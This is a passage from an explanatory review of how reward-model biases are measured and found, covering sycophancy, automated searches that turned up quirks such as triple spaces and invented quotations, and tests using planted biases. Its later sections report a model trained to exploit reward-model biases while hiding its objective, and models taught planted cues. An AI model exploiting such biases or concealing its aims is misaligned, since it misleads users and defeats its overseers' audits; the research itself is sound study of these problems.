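The low miscalibration is only weak reassurance, though, because people and reward models both prefer lists nearly 90% of the time and would mostly agree even if the models couldn't tell a good list from a bad one. If their choices were unrelated, they would disagree on 19% of pairs, and the measured figure is about 15%. Since people and models prefer lists equally often, the disagreements must split evenly. In about 7.5 pairs per 100, people preferred prose and the models preferred the list, and in another 7.5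 the reverse happened. People preferred prose in only about 10.5 pairs per 100, so the models chose the list in roughly 70% of those cases. That estimate depends on about ten pairs and is very rough, but these cases matter most, because training a policy on such scores would do little to teach it when to write a paragraph.

There is also some doubt about the pairs themselves, because the instruction the paper prints for removing structure is a copy of its instruction for removing agreeable language. This is probably a printing error. If that instruction had been used, both versions in a pair would have kept their lists, and such a strong preference between them would be unlikely.

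Treating a preference that a reward model shares with people as a bias can make the model worse. Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the model's preference for each attribute by retraining. They took comparisons in which neither response had the attribute, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response, and trained the reward model to keep preferring the chosen one. This teaches the model to associate the attribute with worse answers, whether or not people like it. The table gives the change in miscalibration, in percentage points.

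| Attribute | Change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

The correction clearly worked for vagueness and jargon, which the models had rewarded more than people did. For sycophancy and structure, where the models' skew had been no greater than people's, agreement with people seems to have fallen slightly, though both intervals include zero. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed, so they would not have shown which corrections were mistakes.

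Retraining on length, jargon and vagueness together reduced the skew for length from 60.1% to 45.2% and for vagueness from about 61% to 38.5%. The skew for jargon fell from 47.5% to about 23%, close to the human skew of 20.9%.

### Cases where the standards conflict

Lists can help in a recipe and hurt in an argument, where the reader needs to see how one point leads to the next. Suppose a test has 60 requests for recipes and 40 for arguments, and a reward model likes lists equally in both:

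| Prompts | People prefer the list | Reward model prefers the list |
|---|---|---|
| 60 recipes | 57 (95%) | 39 (65%) |
| 40 arguments | 8 (20%) | 26 (65%) |
| All 100 | 65 (65%) | 65 (65%) |

The model's overall skew matches people's exactly, but the model undervalues lists in recipes and overvalues them in arguments. It disagrees with people on at least 36 of the 100 pairs. Measuring miscalibration would reveal the problem, and splitting the results by type of prompt would explain it. Knowing which answers are correct doesn't help here, because the recipe is equally accurate in either format.

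Sycophancy is harder to classify because people tend to like receiving it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025) reports two experiments on advice about personal conflicts. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a dilemma where readers of a Reddit forum had judged the person to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either affirmed the person's actions or didn't. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an affirming or non-affirming assistant.

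In both experiments, participants rated the affirming replies about 9% higher in quality. In the imagined dilemmas, these replies also made participants 62% surer that they had been right and 28% less willing to repair the relationship. In the real conflicts, they were 25% surer and 10% less willing. The version that Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in 2026 has three experiments with 2,405 participants and also reports that affirming replies made people less willing to take responsibility and repair the relationship.

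A reward model that favors affirmation is tracking quality if the standard is the participants' quality ratings, but biased if the standard is the forum's verdict. Both standards are human majorities, but the reply approves of the participants' own conduct, real or imagined, while the forum's members are bystanders. The voters in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* were also bystanders, reading an answer to someone else's opinion, and they split about evenly. Annotators who grade strangers' conversations may therefore underestimate how much real users will reward flattery.

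Measuring consequences is probably the best available approach for this case, since advice isn't good merely because it felt good at the time. But willingness to apologize is a good outcome only if the person has something to apologize for. That was a reasonable assumption for the imagined dilemmas, which outsiders had judged clearly. It is less safe for the real conflicts, because the researchers deliberately asked participants to recall ambiguous ones.

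Wang and colleagues found one candidate bias using prompts from users who wanted confirmation of a conspiracy theory. They flagged it because, in an earlier round of testing, the reward model scored responses higher when they suggested speaking with a mental health professional if the topic was causing distress, while the judge preferred responses without that suggestion. In one pair, a user says that contrails are a cover for population control and asks for validation. The original response is "I can't help with that." The rewrite adds advice to consider seeing a professional "if this is causing you distress."

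Both versions are equally correct. The judge's preference is easy to defend, since the user has mentioned no distress and may take the suggestion as an insult. The suggestion seems even more out of place in another pair, which concerns the belief that the rapper Tupac Shakur is alive in Cuba. Yet a safety specification could reasonably ask for it when someone describes fear or sleeplessness. The reward model may have learned a sound rule and applied it too widely. To test this, a researcher could write two sets of prompts about the same theories, one with signs of distress and one without. If the suggestion raised the score equally in both, the model would be rewarding it regardless of the distress that justifies it.

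The researchers also removed candidates by hand when they thought people wouldn't mind them, so the selection depended on their own judgment as well as the judge's.

### A procedure for deciding

These cases suggest an order in which to apply the standards:

1. Choose one type of prompt and one specific edit, then read enough pairs to confirm that the versions differ mainly in the attribute.
2. If the prompts have checkable answers, test whether the attribute can lift a wrong answer above a right one. If it does so regularly, treat the preference as a bias even if people like the attribute.
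3. If both versions are equally correct, look for a written rule that clearly covers this type of prompt, and follow it.
4. If there is no such rule, collect several human votes on each pair. Compare the skews, then compare the miscalibration with the level that unrelated choices would give and the level that disagreement among the voters makes unavoidable.
5. Consider whether the attribute could sway the voters for the wrong reasons, as flattery can. If so, add votes from people with no stake in the answer, or measure what users believe and do afterward.
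6. Use a judge to cover more pairs only after checking that it agrees with people on this attribute.
7. Report the preference as a bias, as fair or as unresolved, and name the standard and the prompts behind the verdict.

For the lists in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, the fourth step shows that the model's preference is fair on average for short questions, but not whether the model can recognize exceptions. Testing that requires more pairs in which people prefer prose. The preference for jargon is a bias for the same kind of question, though specialists might vote differently. Outsiders' votes can't determine whether a preference for sycophancy is a bias, so the fifth step is necessary.

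More data cannot settle every choice. Someone has to decide whose votes count, and a majority can overrule a minority that has good reasons for its preference, such as the 18% of annotators in Community Alignment who preferred paragraphs to bullet points. Developers must also weigh a user's satisfaction today against the state of their friendships next month. The second step puts accuracy ahead of approval, which most people would accept for a question about medication but perhaps not for a comforting reply to a grieving person.

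How large a gap is worth correcting also depends on a judgment about which mistake is worse. A developer of a mental health service might accept many unnecessary suggestions of professional help to avoid missing one person who needed it, while a developer of a general assistant might find the same rate patronizing. They could get identical test results from the same reward model and reasonably disagree about whether it has a bias.

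## Searching automatically for unknown biases

Most of the methods described so far can measure an attribute's effect only after someone has named the attribute. Skywork-V2-8B, for example, often gives higher scores to responses with triple spaces between words, which few people would think to check. To find such preferences, researchers have language models suggest attributes, then test each suggestion on the reward model.

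### Contrastive explanations with 15 attributes

An early system automated the tests but not the choice of attributes. In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2025) tried to explain why a reward model scores one response above another. They had GPT-4o make the higher-scoring response worse, and the lower-scoring one better, on each of 15 attributes, including clarity, correctness, harmlessness, assertiveness and verbosity. To keep the edits small, GPT-4o first picked out the words relevant to the attribute, then edited around them. The reward model then scored all 30 new versions. A version that reverses the ranking is called a counterfactual, and one that doesn't is called a semifactual.

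In the paper's illustration, a student asks how to pass a chemistry exam. The reward model prefers "Revise bonding types and practise with a friend" to a vague suggestion to read a book. Rewriting the preferred answer to say only to revise "some things" lowers its score, but it still ranks first. Rewriting it to tell the student to copy from a friend reverses the ranking. This ranking therefore depends more on harmlessness than on that helpful detail. Each attribute's flip rate is the share of its rewrites that reverse the ranking over many comparisons.

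Jiang and colleagues tested three small reward models from the OpenAssistant project. Only one was trained on comparisons about harmlessness, and its rankings on harmful requests flipped most often after edits to harmlessness, sensitivity, neutrality and willingness to answer. This suggests that the flip rates measure real differences between the models. When a user brought up betting on dog fights, the same model favored a response that avoided the question, but it scored that response even higher after GPT-4o made it disrespectful to the user or added incorrect information. Two 8-billion-parameter reward models also sometimes preferred disrespectful versions.

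The researchers noticed this by reading examples, since a flip rate for "appropriateness" doesn't show which kind of inappropriate wording the model favors. They took some of their 15 attributes from earlier papers and got others by asking language models for ideas. Other researchers can change the list, but the method only tests for attributes on it, and triple spaces fit none of the 15.

### An evolutionary search

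Wang and colleagues searched for biases without a preset list. They wrote short descriptions of 20 topics, such as medical advice, dream interpretation and workplace emails, and had language models turn each into a set of user prompts. Six open language models with 1 to 72 billion parameters answered the prompts, and Skywork-V2-8B scored the answers.

Another language model then read several answers to the same prompt, sorted by score, and suggested attributes that might explain the order. The researchers reversed the scores they showed it, so the answers with the highest rewards appeared to be the worst, which encouraged it to look for flaws in them. They also didn't tell it that they were looking for reward model biases, because it might have repeated well-known ones. After merging suggestions with similar meanings, they had 64 candidate attributes for each topic.

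To test a candidate attribute $A$, a rewriter adds it to a sample of answers. $R(A)$ is the average change in reward, and $J(A)$ is the share of pairs in which the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the version with the attribute, counting ties as half. An attribute counts as a bias if the reward model tends to reward it ($R(A) > 0$) but the judge tends to prefer answers without it ($J(A) < 0.5$).

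The search therefore has two aims, a high $R$ and a low $J$. Combining them into one number would require deciding how many reward points are worth a given change in the judge's preference. Pareto selection avoids this decision. One candidate dominates another if it does at least as well on both aims and better on at least one. The candidates that no other candidate dominates form the Pareto frontier. Here are four invented candidates:

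| Candidate | Change in reward | How often the judge prefers the attribute |
|---|---|---|
| A | +0.9 | 45% |
| B | +0.5 | 20% |
| C | +0.3 | 30% |
| D | −0.2 | 2% |

B dominates C because B raises the reward more and the judge rates it lower. Nothing dominates A, B or D, so these three form the frontier and get the first places in the next round. C gets a place only if any are left. When a frontier has more members than there are places, the search takes those with the largest reward effects.

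Before this step, the search discards up to 40% of the candidates for having the lowest reward effects, but never one whose effect is positive. It also discards up to 30% for being the ones the judge favors most, but never one the judge disfavors. An attribute that lowers the reward can still survive if enough others lower it more.

In each later round, a language model writes four variations on each of the 16 surviving attributes, using the record of how earlier versions performed. The search then compares the survivors and their variations on a new batch of prompts. After five rounds, it has proposed 320 attributes for a topic and kept 10. Wang and colleagues tested these 10 on held-out prompts with all three of their rewriters. They then removed duplicates and harmless attributes by hand and tested the rest again on a third set of prompts.

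### What the search found

Seventeen candidates, from 7 of the 20 topics, reached the final test. Ten passed, with statistically significant results for both the reward model and the judge. The 17 included beginning an answer about politics with "As an AI, I provide objective analysis without personal or political bias", claiming to learn continuously from conversations, reporting the findings of a search that never took place, and offering a silent version of every idea for a TikTok video.

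The reward model can have strong preferences even in the other 13 topics, where the search found no candidates. For example, Skywork-V2-8B strongly prefers lists in how-to guides. The judge probably prefers them there too, and the search excludes preferences that the judge shares. Wang and colleagues expect that other biases remain undiscovered, although their recall test with planted biases suggests that they missed none that were both obvious and widespread.

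The triple-space bias came from questions about politics. One of the sampled answers happened to contain a typo, which led to a candidate about spelling. The table follows its descendants:

| Round | Attribute | Change in reward | How often the judge preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typographical errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
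| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The first two attributes lowered the reward, so a search that kept only attributes with positive effects would have dropped this line at the start. Doubled words probably survived because the judge scored them 0%, which no other candidate could beat. Each round used a different small batch of prompts, so the fall from 0.91 to 0.41 may be partly noise.

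Wang and colleagues then tested triple spaces on all the topics, with 240 pairs per topic. The reward model usually preferred the triple spaces when the prompt was conversational and asked for plain text.

Another candidate was a short quotation from a named official or agency, given as evidence without a citation. It came from questions about plausible but made-up events. In one pair, a user asks whether a patch for the video game Elden Ring secretly let PlayStation and PC users play together. The original answer says this can't be verified. The rewrite adds a quotation attributed to the game's developer, "No crossplay changes."

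The researchers suspected that the reward model liked invented detail in general, not just quotations. Before looking at the final test results, they wrote their own attribute, "includes specific details that are subtly false". As described earlier, this attribute raised the score by 2.52 points, although the judge usually preferred the original. The researchers had told the rewriters to keep the length and tone about the same and not to turn refusals into answers, so such changes are less likely to explain the increase. They speculate that a preference for invented detail is one reason language models become more convincing during training on human feedback.

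### Off-target changes during a search

Almost all of these measurements compare an original answer with a single rewrite, so they include the effects of off-target changes. A search makes this problem worse because it tests hundreds of descriptions and keeps those with the largest effects, which favors any description that leads the rewriter to improve the answer in some other way.

The judge provides some protection, because a rewrite that makes the whole answer better should also get a higher rating from the judge, which makes the attribute less likely to count as a bias. But suppose an attribute has no effect on the reward, greatly lowers the judge's rating, and always comes with tidying by the rewriter that adds 0.2 points to the reward. The reward then rises while the judge still rates the original higher, so the search reports a bias that doesn't exist.

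Wang and colleagues also discouraged the search from proposing attributes that would require major changes. This was in addition to the precautions described earlier, such as asking for minimal edits and using rewriters from three companies.

These precautions work better for some attributes than for others. A short program could insert triple spaces without a language model, which would rule out off-target changes. By contrast, one of the 17 candidates is a three- or four-step checklist for reporting bad behavior to a platform or the police, which no rewriter can add without making the answer longer and more informative.

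### Deep and flat search

A simpler approach would be to propose all 320 attributes at the start and keep the best. Wang and colleagues compared three ways of spending the same number of proposals: five rounds with four variations per survivor, three rounds with eight, and a single round. To score each search, they sorted the biases it found from the largest reward effect to the smallest and computed

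$$\sum_i R(A_i)\,\Big(1 - \max_{k<i}\, s_{ik}\Big),$$

where $s_{ik}$ measures how similar in meaning two descriptions are. Two biases with effects of 1.0 and 0.8 and a similarity of 0.9 contribute $1.0 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 1.08$. If their similarity is only 0.2, they contribute 1.64. The formula therefore gives little credit for finding the same bias twice.

The five-round search did best, followed by the three-round search. But the researchers ran each version only once, and only six topics produced any biases that passed the tests. They say firm conclusions would need more runs. The comparison also doesn't isolate the benefit of mutation. A candidate that lasts through several rounds must do well on several batches of prompts, while the flat search chooses its finalists using a single batch of 32 prompts. Some of the deep search's advantage may come from this retesting, so a flat search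 that retested its best candidates might close part of the gap.

### Training a model to explain scores

An evolutionary search has to start again for every topic and reward model. For each reward model, He et al. instead trained an explainer, a language model that reads a pair of responses and describes behaviors that might account for the difference in their scores.

The researchers trained the explainer in two stages. It first learned to imitate explanations that GPT-4o had written for 4,825 pairs. It then generated several candidate explanations for each of another 4,000 pairs, and the researchers ran these through the add-and-remove test described earlier. An explanation passed if both edits moved the score in the predicted direction. The researchers matched the explanations that passed with an equal number that failed, then trained the explainer to favor the kind that passed using direct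 preference optimization, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse outputs.

The table shows what share of the explanations for new pairs passed both tests. The explainer in the last two rows is built on Qwen3-4B, a small open language model.

| Source of the explanations | FsfairX | Skywork-V2-1.7B | RM-Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preset attributes from Jiang and colleagues | 21.1% | 23.1% | 19.2% |
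| GPT-4o | 35.6% | 35.0% | 38.1% |
| Explainer after imitating GPT-4o | 32.3% | 27.1% | 38.0% |
| Explainer after training on test results | 48.4% | 41.4% | 42.9% |

Training on the test results helped with all three reward models, but even with the best combination of explainer and reward model, only 48.4% of explanations passed both tests. The tests are also lenient, because a change of any size in the right direction counts as a success. If each edit moved the score up or down at random, an irrelevant explanation would pass both tests 25% of the time. The preset attributes did worse than that, perhaps because they often misdescribed the pair. For FsfairX, a language model rated how well they captured the direction of the difference at 0.49 out of 2, compared with 1.67 for the trained explainer.

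An explanation that passes both tests may describe a bias or a good reason for a higher score. In one pair, the responses answer whether a MacBook has three or four legs. The lower-scoring response says it typically has four, and adding a description of the laptop's physical structure raised its score by 5.7 points, as it should have. In another pair, the responses try to solve 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, whose solution is v = −1. The higher-scoring response works through several steps and gets 24, while the other simply states 4, which is also wrong. Adding a step-by-step explanation to the shorter response raised its score by 1.3 points, and removing the explanation from the longer one lowered its score by 3.6. The explainer had correctly identified something RM-Mistral-7B rewards, but here the model was rewarding the appearance of work that led to a wrong answer.

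To separate biases from good reasons, He and colleagues kept an explanation only if it passed both tests and people had preferred the response that the reward model scored lower. From 50 response pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, they identified six suspected biases: padding, polished language, repeating the user's details, broadening the topic, assertive wording, and precise statements of uncertainty.

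Human preferences are weaker evidence here than they seem, because people judged the original pair and not the edit. Suppose a reward model prefers a polished response that contains a factual error, and people prefer a plainer, correct one. Polish may pass both tests even if people liked it and rejected the response because of the error. The sample was also small. If the reward model agreed with people on 70% of the pairs, only 15 pairs would have been left to search.

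Retraining provides some further evidence. The researchers added the suspected biases to rejected responses, then trained RM-Mistral-7B on a mix of these and ordinary preference data. Its accuracy on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to reward hacking, rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on the same amount of ordinary data alone raised it to 76.2%, so about 70% of the gain did not depend on the discovered biases. The biases made more difference on JudgeBiasBench, where accuracy rose from 69.0% to 74.5%, compared with 70.1% for ordinary data alone.

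### Searching judges and preference data

*BiasScope* applies a similar idea to judges, starting with a list of seven known biases. A stronger language model, Qwen2.5-72B, rewrites the wrong answers in a dataset to show one of these biases, and the judge chooses between the right and wrong answers and explains its choice. When the judge is wrong, it explains its reasoning in more depth, and the stronger model names the bias that the explanation suggests. The explanation may not give the judge's real reasons, so the method treats the suspected bias only as a hypothesis. To test it, the stronger model adds the bias to all the wrong answers in JudgeBench, where correctness is objective. If the judge's error rate rises, *BiasScope* adds the bias to the list it uses to provoke mistakes in the next round.

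The automated search found between 14 and 48 biases for each of seven judges, including preferences for novel information and for answers that exactly match the source text. On average, the biases raised a judge's error rate by 4.5 to 10.8 percentage points.

Length may explain much of this kind of increase. In a separate test on RewardBench, biased rewrites raised the error rate of the judge Llama-3.1-8B from 24.9% to 46.4%, but cutting the rewrites to about the length of the original answers lowered it to 27.9%. The paper treats the remaining 3-point increase as evidence that length isn't the main cause. That conclusion seems too strong, although cutting off the end of an answer may also have removed the biased text.

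Ravuru and Srivastava restrict the search to attributes that a short program can detect, such as whether a response has more than 300 words. GPT-4o reads examples without their labels and writes the programs. Running them on thousands of texts takes almost no compute, and nobody has to judge whether an attribute is present. However, no short program can reliably detect flattery or a misleading implication, so the search misses such attributes.

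Their method, UNMASK, follows this search with the editing test described earlier, which is needed because a model may not rely on the patterns the search finds. In an experiment with two collections of movie reviews, the search found ten patterns in each that strongly predicted whether a review was positive. Thirteen of these 20 were common enough to test, and the classifier relied on none of them. The RewardBench 2 results come from the search alone, so they describe the benchmark, and a reward model might or might not share its patterns. For example, in the category that tests whether a response stays on topic, responses longer than 300 words had 6.4 times the odds of being rejected.

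A reward model's internal activity could also supply hypotheses. Wang and colleagues looked for undesirable entries in sparse autoencoders that raised the reward, but their early attempts were less fruitful than the language model search. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* also expresses doubt that the method, as then implemented, could find spurious features in a large dataset without guidance. It questions whether the method would work better than reading the responses a reward model scores highly.

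### Flukes among hundreds of tests

Testing hundreds of attributes will usually produce some large effects by chance. Suppose none of 320 attributes has any effect, and each measurement has a standard error of 0.2 points. The largest measured effect will still be about 0.6 points on average. If researchers measure that attribute again on new prompts, the measured effect will be zero on average. The effects reported during a search are therefore inflated, so the final test needs prompts that were not used to select the attributes.

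Wang and colleagues also corrected for the number of final tests. For each candidate, they computed a p-value for each of the three rewriters, which is the probability of a result at least that strong if there were no effect. They doubled the second smallest p-value to test whether the effect exists for at least two rewriters. They then multiplied by 17, the number of candidates, and required a result below 0.01. For example, if the three p-values are 0.00001, 0.0001 and 0.3, the corrected value is $0.0001 \times 2 \times 17 = 0.0034$, so the candidate passes this test despite the third rewriter's high p-value. Each candidate had to pass the test for both the reward model and the judge.

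This standard is strict because at least two of the three p-values have to be below about 0.0003, so some of the seven candidates that failed could be real biases with smaller effects. But a tiny p-value only rules out chance, so the effect for a candidate that passed could still come from off-target changes that all three rewriters make.

*BiasScope* has no such safeguard, since it accepts a bias if the error rate rises by any amount. Suppose a useless rewrite changes 10% of a judge's verdicts on 620 pairs, in random directions. The error rate will rise slightly almost half the time, and each rise will count as a discovery. These rises would average only about 1 point, well below the reported averages, so chance can't explain most of the overall increase. But the number of biases found means little, and finding 48 in one judge and 14 in another doesn't show that the first has more than three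 times as many. Larger datasets also yielded more biases. For one judge, quadrupling the dataset raised the number from 12 to 27. More data may expose more real biases, but it also produces more candidates that can pass by chance.

UNMASK controls the expected share of false discoveries among the patterns it reports, and it checks each pattern on held-out data. In RewardBench 2, responses containing the names of Hogwarts houses from *Harry Potter* tended to be among the chosen ones, and this pattern passed. The researchers dismiss it as noise specific to one topic. The pattern occurs in both halves of the data, probably because both contain questions to which those names are correct answers. Checking on held-out data can't reveal this kind of quirk when the held-out data comes from the same source.

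### Descriptions that are too narrow

A search may find a real effect but describe it badly, as with the unsourced quotation. A developer who trained a reward model to stop rewarding such quotations might leave its preference for other invented details untouched. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend reading the pairs at the end of a search, even when the statistics are convincing.

Even "subtly false details" may be too narrow a description. In the printed examples from this topic, most of the original answers are disclaimers that the information can't be verified or provided. The reward model may simply score any specific statement above a bare disclaimer, whether or not the statement is true. A researcher could test this with questions about real events, adding true details to one copy of each answer and false details to another. If both raised the score equally, the bias would be a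 preference for specific detail, regardless of whether it is true. If only the false details raised it, the bias would be stranger and more serious.

The search's two-part goal can lead to narrow descriptions. Triple spaces raised the reward less than "extra spacing" had, but the judge disfavored them more, so they counted as an improvement on one aim. A search that rewards disagreement with the judge will tend to find extreme versions of an attribute, while the reward model may also favor milder versions that a policy is more likely to write. Testing a few broader and milder descriptions of each confirmed bias would help find its limits.

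### Blind spots that the judge shares

The search by Wang and colleagues can find only preferences on which the reward model and the judge disagree. If both favor flattery, $J(A)$ is above 0.5 and the search discards it, however much it raises the reward. This is a realistic concern because the three judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested favored sycophantic responses far more often than people did. A search that relied on any of those judges would probably miss a reward model's bias toward sycophancy.

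Different language models seem to share weaknesses. *BiasScope* took ten biases found in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small judge, and used them to make 6,200 new versions of JudgeBench questions. The researchers kept the versions that another model, Qwen3-32B, got wrong whichever order the answers were in, then removed faulty items by hand, which left 1,178. On these, GPT-4o chose the wrong answer 74.7% of the time. Four of the five strong judges tested did no better than guessing, while the fifth, Doubao-Seed-1.6, was wrong only 20.4% of the time.

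This is suggestive, but the filter makes the overlap look larger than it is. Keeping only the questions that Qwen3-32B got wrong also selects the hardest questions, which GPT-4o might have missed without any added bias. A fairer test would compare GPT-4o's errors on these items with its errors on the original questions. Doubao's result shows that the weaknesses aren't universal, so the choice of judge could matter more than Wang and colleagues expect.

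Benchmarks with known correct answers, such as JudgeBench, avoid the problem. For style, people would have to vote on a sample of the attributes the judge approved of, as well as those it flagged. Wang and colleagues considered people's likely reactions when they removed candidates by hand, but only after the judge had discarded every candidate it approved of.

A second reward model could also replace the judge. Wang and colleagues point out that their search works for any two scorers, even if neither is right. Comparing two reward models trained on different data could expose the unusual preferences of each, and people would then decide which model was mistaken. The search would still miss preferences that both had learned, perhaps from annotators with the same habits.

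## Checking a diagnostic against planted biases

When a search reports ten biases in a reward model, nobody can look up how many it missed, because no complete list of the model's preferences exists. The ten findings show that the search can find something, but not how often it overlooks a bias or raises a false alarm. Measuring those rates requires a case with a known answer. Researchers create one by planting a bias, which they can do in four places:

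- In the evaluation data, they make an attribute accompany something else that affects the score, as RATE's test did with typos in reviews that began with a vowel. The attribute's true effect is about zero, so the test catches false alarms.
- In the score, they add a fixed bonus whenever a response has the attribute. They then know the size of the planted effect exactly.
- In the preference data, they make the attribute common among chosen responses and train a reward model on the result. They know what the data encourage, but the model may not have learned it.
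- In the policy, they train a language model to behave in a certain way. This tests methods for examining policies, not scorers.

### A bonus added to the score

Wang and colleagues planted known biases to test whether their discovery pipeline would miss them. They chose three attributes that a simple text-matching rule can detect: opening with a filler such as "Sure" or "Certainly", Markdown section headers, and bulleted or numbered lists. The pipeline looks for attributes that raise a reward model's score but lower a judge's, so they used the same reward model in both roles. When a response had the planted attribute, they added $b$ points to its score in one role and subtracted $b$ in the other. They also added random noise to both scores to represent the effects of everything else in the response. They then checked whether the language model that proposes the initial candidates named the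 planted attribute.

One experiment fixed the bonus for affirmative openings and varied the noise. The proposer could still name the attribute when the bonus was very small compared with the noise. Another experiment varied how common the attribute was in the sampled responses. Detection was best when a substantial share of responses had the attribute and a substantial share lacked it.

The proposer has fewer chances to compare answers with and without an attribute when the attribute is rare. Suppose it reads six answers to a prompt, and each has the attribute with probability $q$. The chance that it reads at least one answer with the attribute and one without is $1 - q^6 - (1-q)^6$, which is 97% when $q = 0.5$ but only 11% when $q = 0.02$. The proposer can't spot an attribute that never appears, so the full search could reach triple spaces only through variations on other candidates.

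Each point in these results comes from only ten trials. If eight of ten succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 49% to 94%, and if five succeed, it runs from 24% to 76%. The experiment can show a broad trend but not precise detection rates.

The proposer also succeeded at high noise levels, but the scores there contain little information about the bonus, so it may have named affirmative openings simply because they are noticeable. Wang and colleagues likewise infer that the proposer doesn't only propose attributes that separate high-scoring responses from low-scoring ones. Trials with no bonus would measure how often it names affirmative openings anyway. Irrelevant proposals do little harm in the full pipeline, which then tests every candidate by rewriting, but the recall test did not cover those later steps.

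A bonus could test part of the rewriting step too. Let $A(y)$ be 1 if response $y$ has the attribute and 0 if not, so that the planted scorer is $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + b\,A(y)$. If a share $p_1$ of the rewrites and a share $p_0$ of the originals have the attribute, then

$$\text{measured effect on } r' - \text{measured effect on } r = b\,(p_1 - p_0).$$

With $b = 1$, $p_1 = 0.95$ and $p_0 = 0.05$, planting the bonus should raise the measured effect by 0.90 points. A lower figure would mean that the rewriter often fails to add the attribute. This check can't detect off-target changes, such as corrected typos, because they move both scores equally and cancel out, but planting typos in the evaluation data can reveal them.

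### Reward models trained on planted correlations

Planting a bias in the preference data is closer to the real problem, because the reward model then acquires the bias through training. But the model may not learn the intended bias, so a diagnostic that finds nothing could be right. Researchers need separate evidence that the model learned the bias before using it to judge a diagnostic.

In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a policy whose better answers tended to contain the word "AI", then had GPT-4.1 rank its answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. Only the chosen response contained the keyword in 41.21% of the resulting comparisons, and only the rejected one did in 0.12%. When two responses had similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the keyword 79.4% of the time, so it wasn't rewarding the word itself.

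A reward model that rewarded only quality could rank most of these training pairs correctly, so training accuracy would not reveal whether a model prefers the keyword. Hahm and colleagues therefore had GPT-4.1-mini write pairs of responses to 1,000 new prompts, with similar content but the keyword in only one response. The reward model scored the keyword version higher in 76.9% of pairs, and the average scores were 5.84 with the keyword and 5.23 without it. This is good evidence that it learned the correlation, especially as the labeler had the opposite preference. However, the check is itself a counterfactual test that relies on a language model's writing, so using this reward model to validate a similar diagnostic would be partly circular without some other check.

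Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, planted the phrase "Yes, you are right.", which a program can insert without changing anything else. In their prompts, a user asks a question and suggests an answer. They put the phrase before 80% of the preferred responses when the suggestion was correct, and before 20% of the rejected responses when it was wrong. If both kinds of prompt are equally common, a response with the phrase is the preferred one 80% of the time.

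They then weakened or reversed this link in the test data and compared the reward model with an "oracle", a model trained on the same data without the phrase. The two models' performance differed by more than 0.15 in some settings. The biased model's worst accuracy was 47%, but a model that had learned nothing would score about the same, so the comparison with the oracle is better evidence that the phrase was responsible.

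Their other experiment gave a clearer result. They trained a reward model to prefer the correct label, positive or negative, for shoe reviews, and selected the training reviews so that positive ones discussed color and negative ones discussed size. When they changed this pattern in the test data, accuracy fell as low as 31%. Random guessing would score about 50%, so the model had almost certainly relied on the planted cue.

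The evidence in Wu and Choudhury (2025), *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, is more indirect. Their reward model was trained to pick the odd one out of five foods, four of which always came from the same category, such as fruit, so "not a fruit" worked as well as the intended rule. When four of the foods came from a different category, the model often did no better than the 20% expected from guessing. Wu and Choudhury conclude that it had probably learned the shortcut, but a model that had learned no general rule would also score 20%. Lists of four vegetables and one fruit would distinguish the two explanations, because a model that rewards anything except fruit would get every one wrong.

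These studies used models with planted biases to demonstrate a vulnerability or test a new training method, not to evaluate a bias diagnostic. They show that reward models can learn planted correlations. Someone who doesn't know the planted attribute could now run RATE or an automatic search on such a model.

### A hidden objective in a policy

The best-known test with planted biases examines a policy rather than a reward model. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to exploit 52 fictional biases of reward models while concealing that it did so. One of these biases is that reward models favor recipes containing chocolate (*Diff Mining*, 2026). Four human teams investigated the model (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025), and three of them found the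 hidden objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026).

It was hard to find because a chocolate recipe looks normal to anyone who hasn't seen the list of planted biases. *Split Personality Training* (2026) notes that outside reviewers can't detect these biases from the outputs alone. In a simple test, the open replication of the model admitted to reward hacking 0% of the time.

The result is encouraging, but the teams' task differed from measuring a reward model's attribute effects. The 52 biases exist only in what the policy learned, so a counterfactual test on a real reward model would probably find no preference for chocolate. Discovering the general objective is also easier than recovering every bias. *Diff Mining*, which compares a model's next-word predictions before and after fine-tuning, found words related to at least a third of the 52 biases in the replication.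 Some appeared only with the right test text. For example, color words appeared with Spanish or multilingual text, which matches a supposed preference for color words in Spanish responses.

A game with human teams can't be repeated once the players know the answer. *AuditBench* therefore replaces them with an AI agent and supplies 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviors, such as deferring to users who are wrong. The researchers first tested each model on 50 scenarios designed to bring out its behavior. Every model showed its behavior more strongly than the original model did, so an audit can't fail because there was nothing to find.

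### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of reported biases that are real, and recall is the share of real biases that the diagnostic reports. If researchers plant ten biases and the diagnostic reports eight attributes, six of which match planted biases, its precision is 6/8, or 75%, and its recall is 6/10, or 60%. A diagnostic that reported every candidate attribute might have perfect recall but very low precision.

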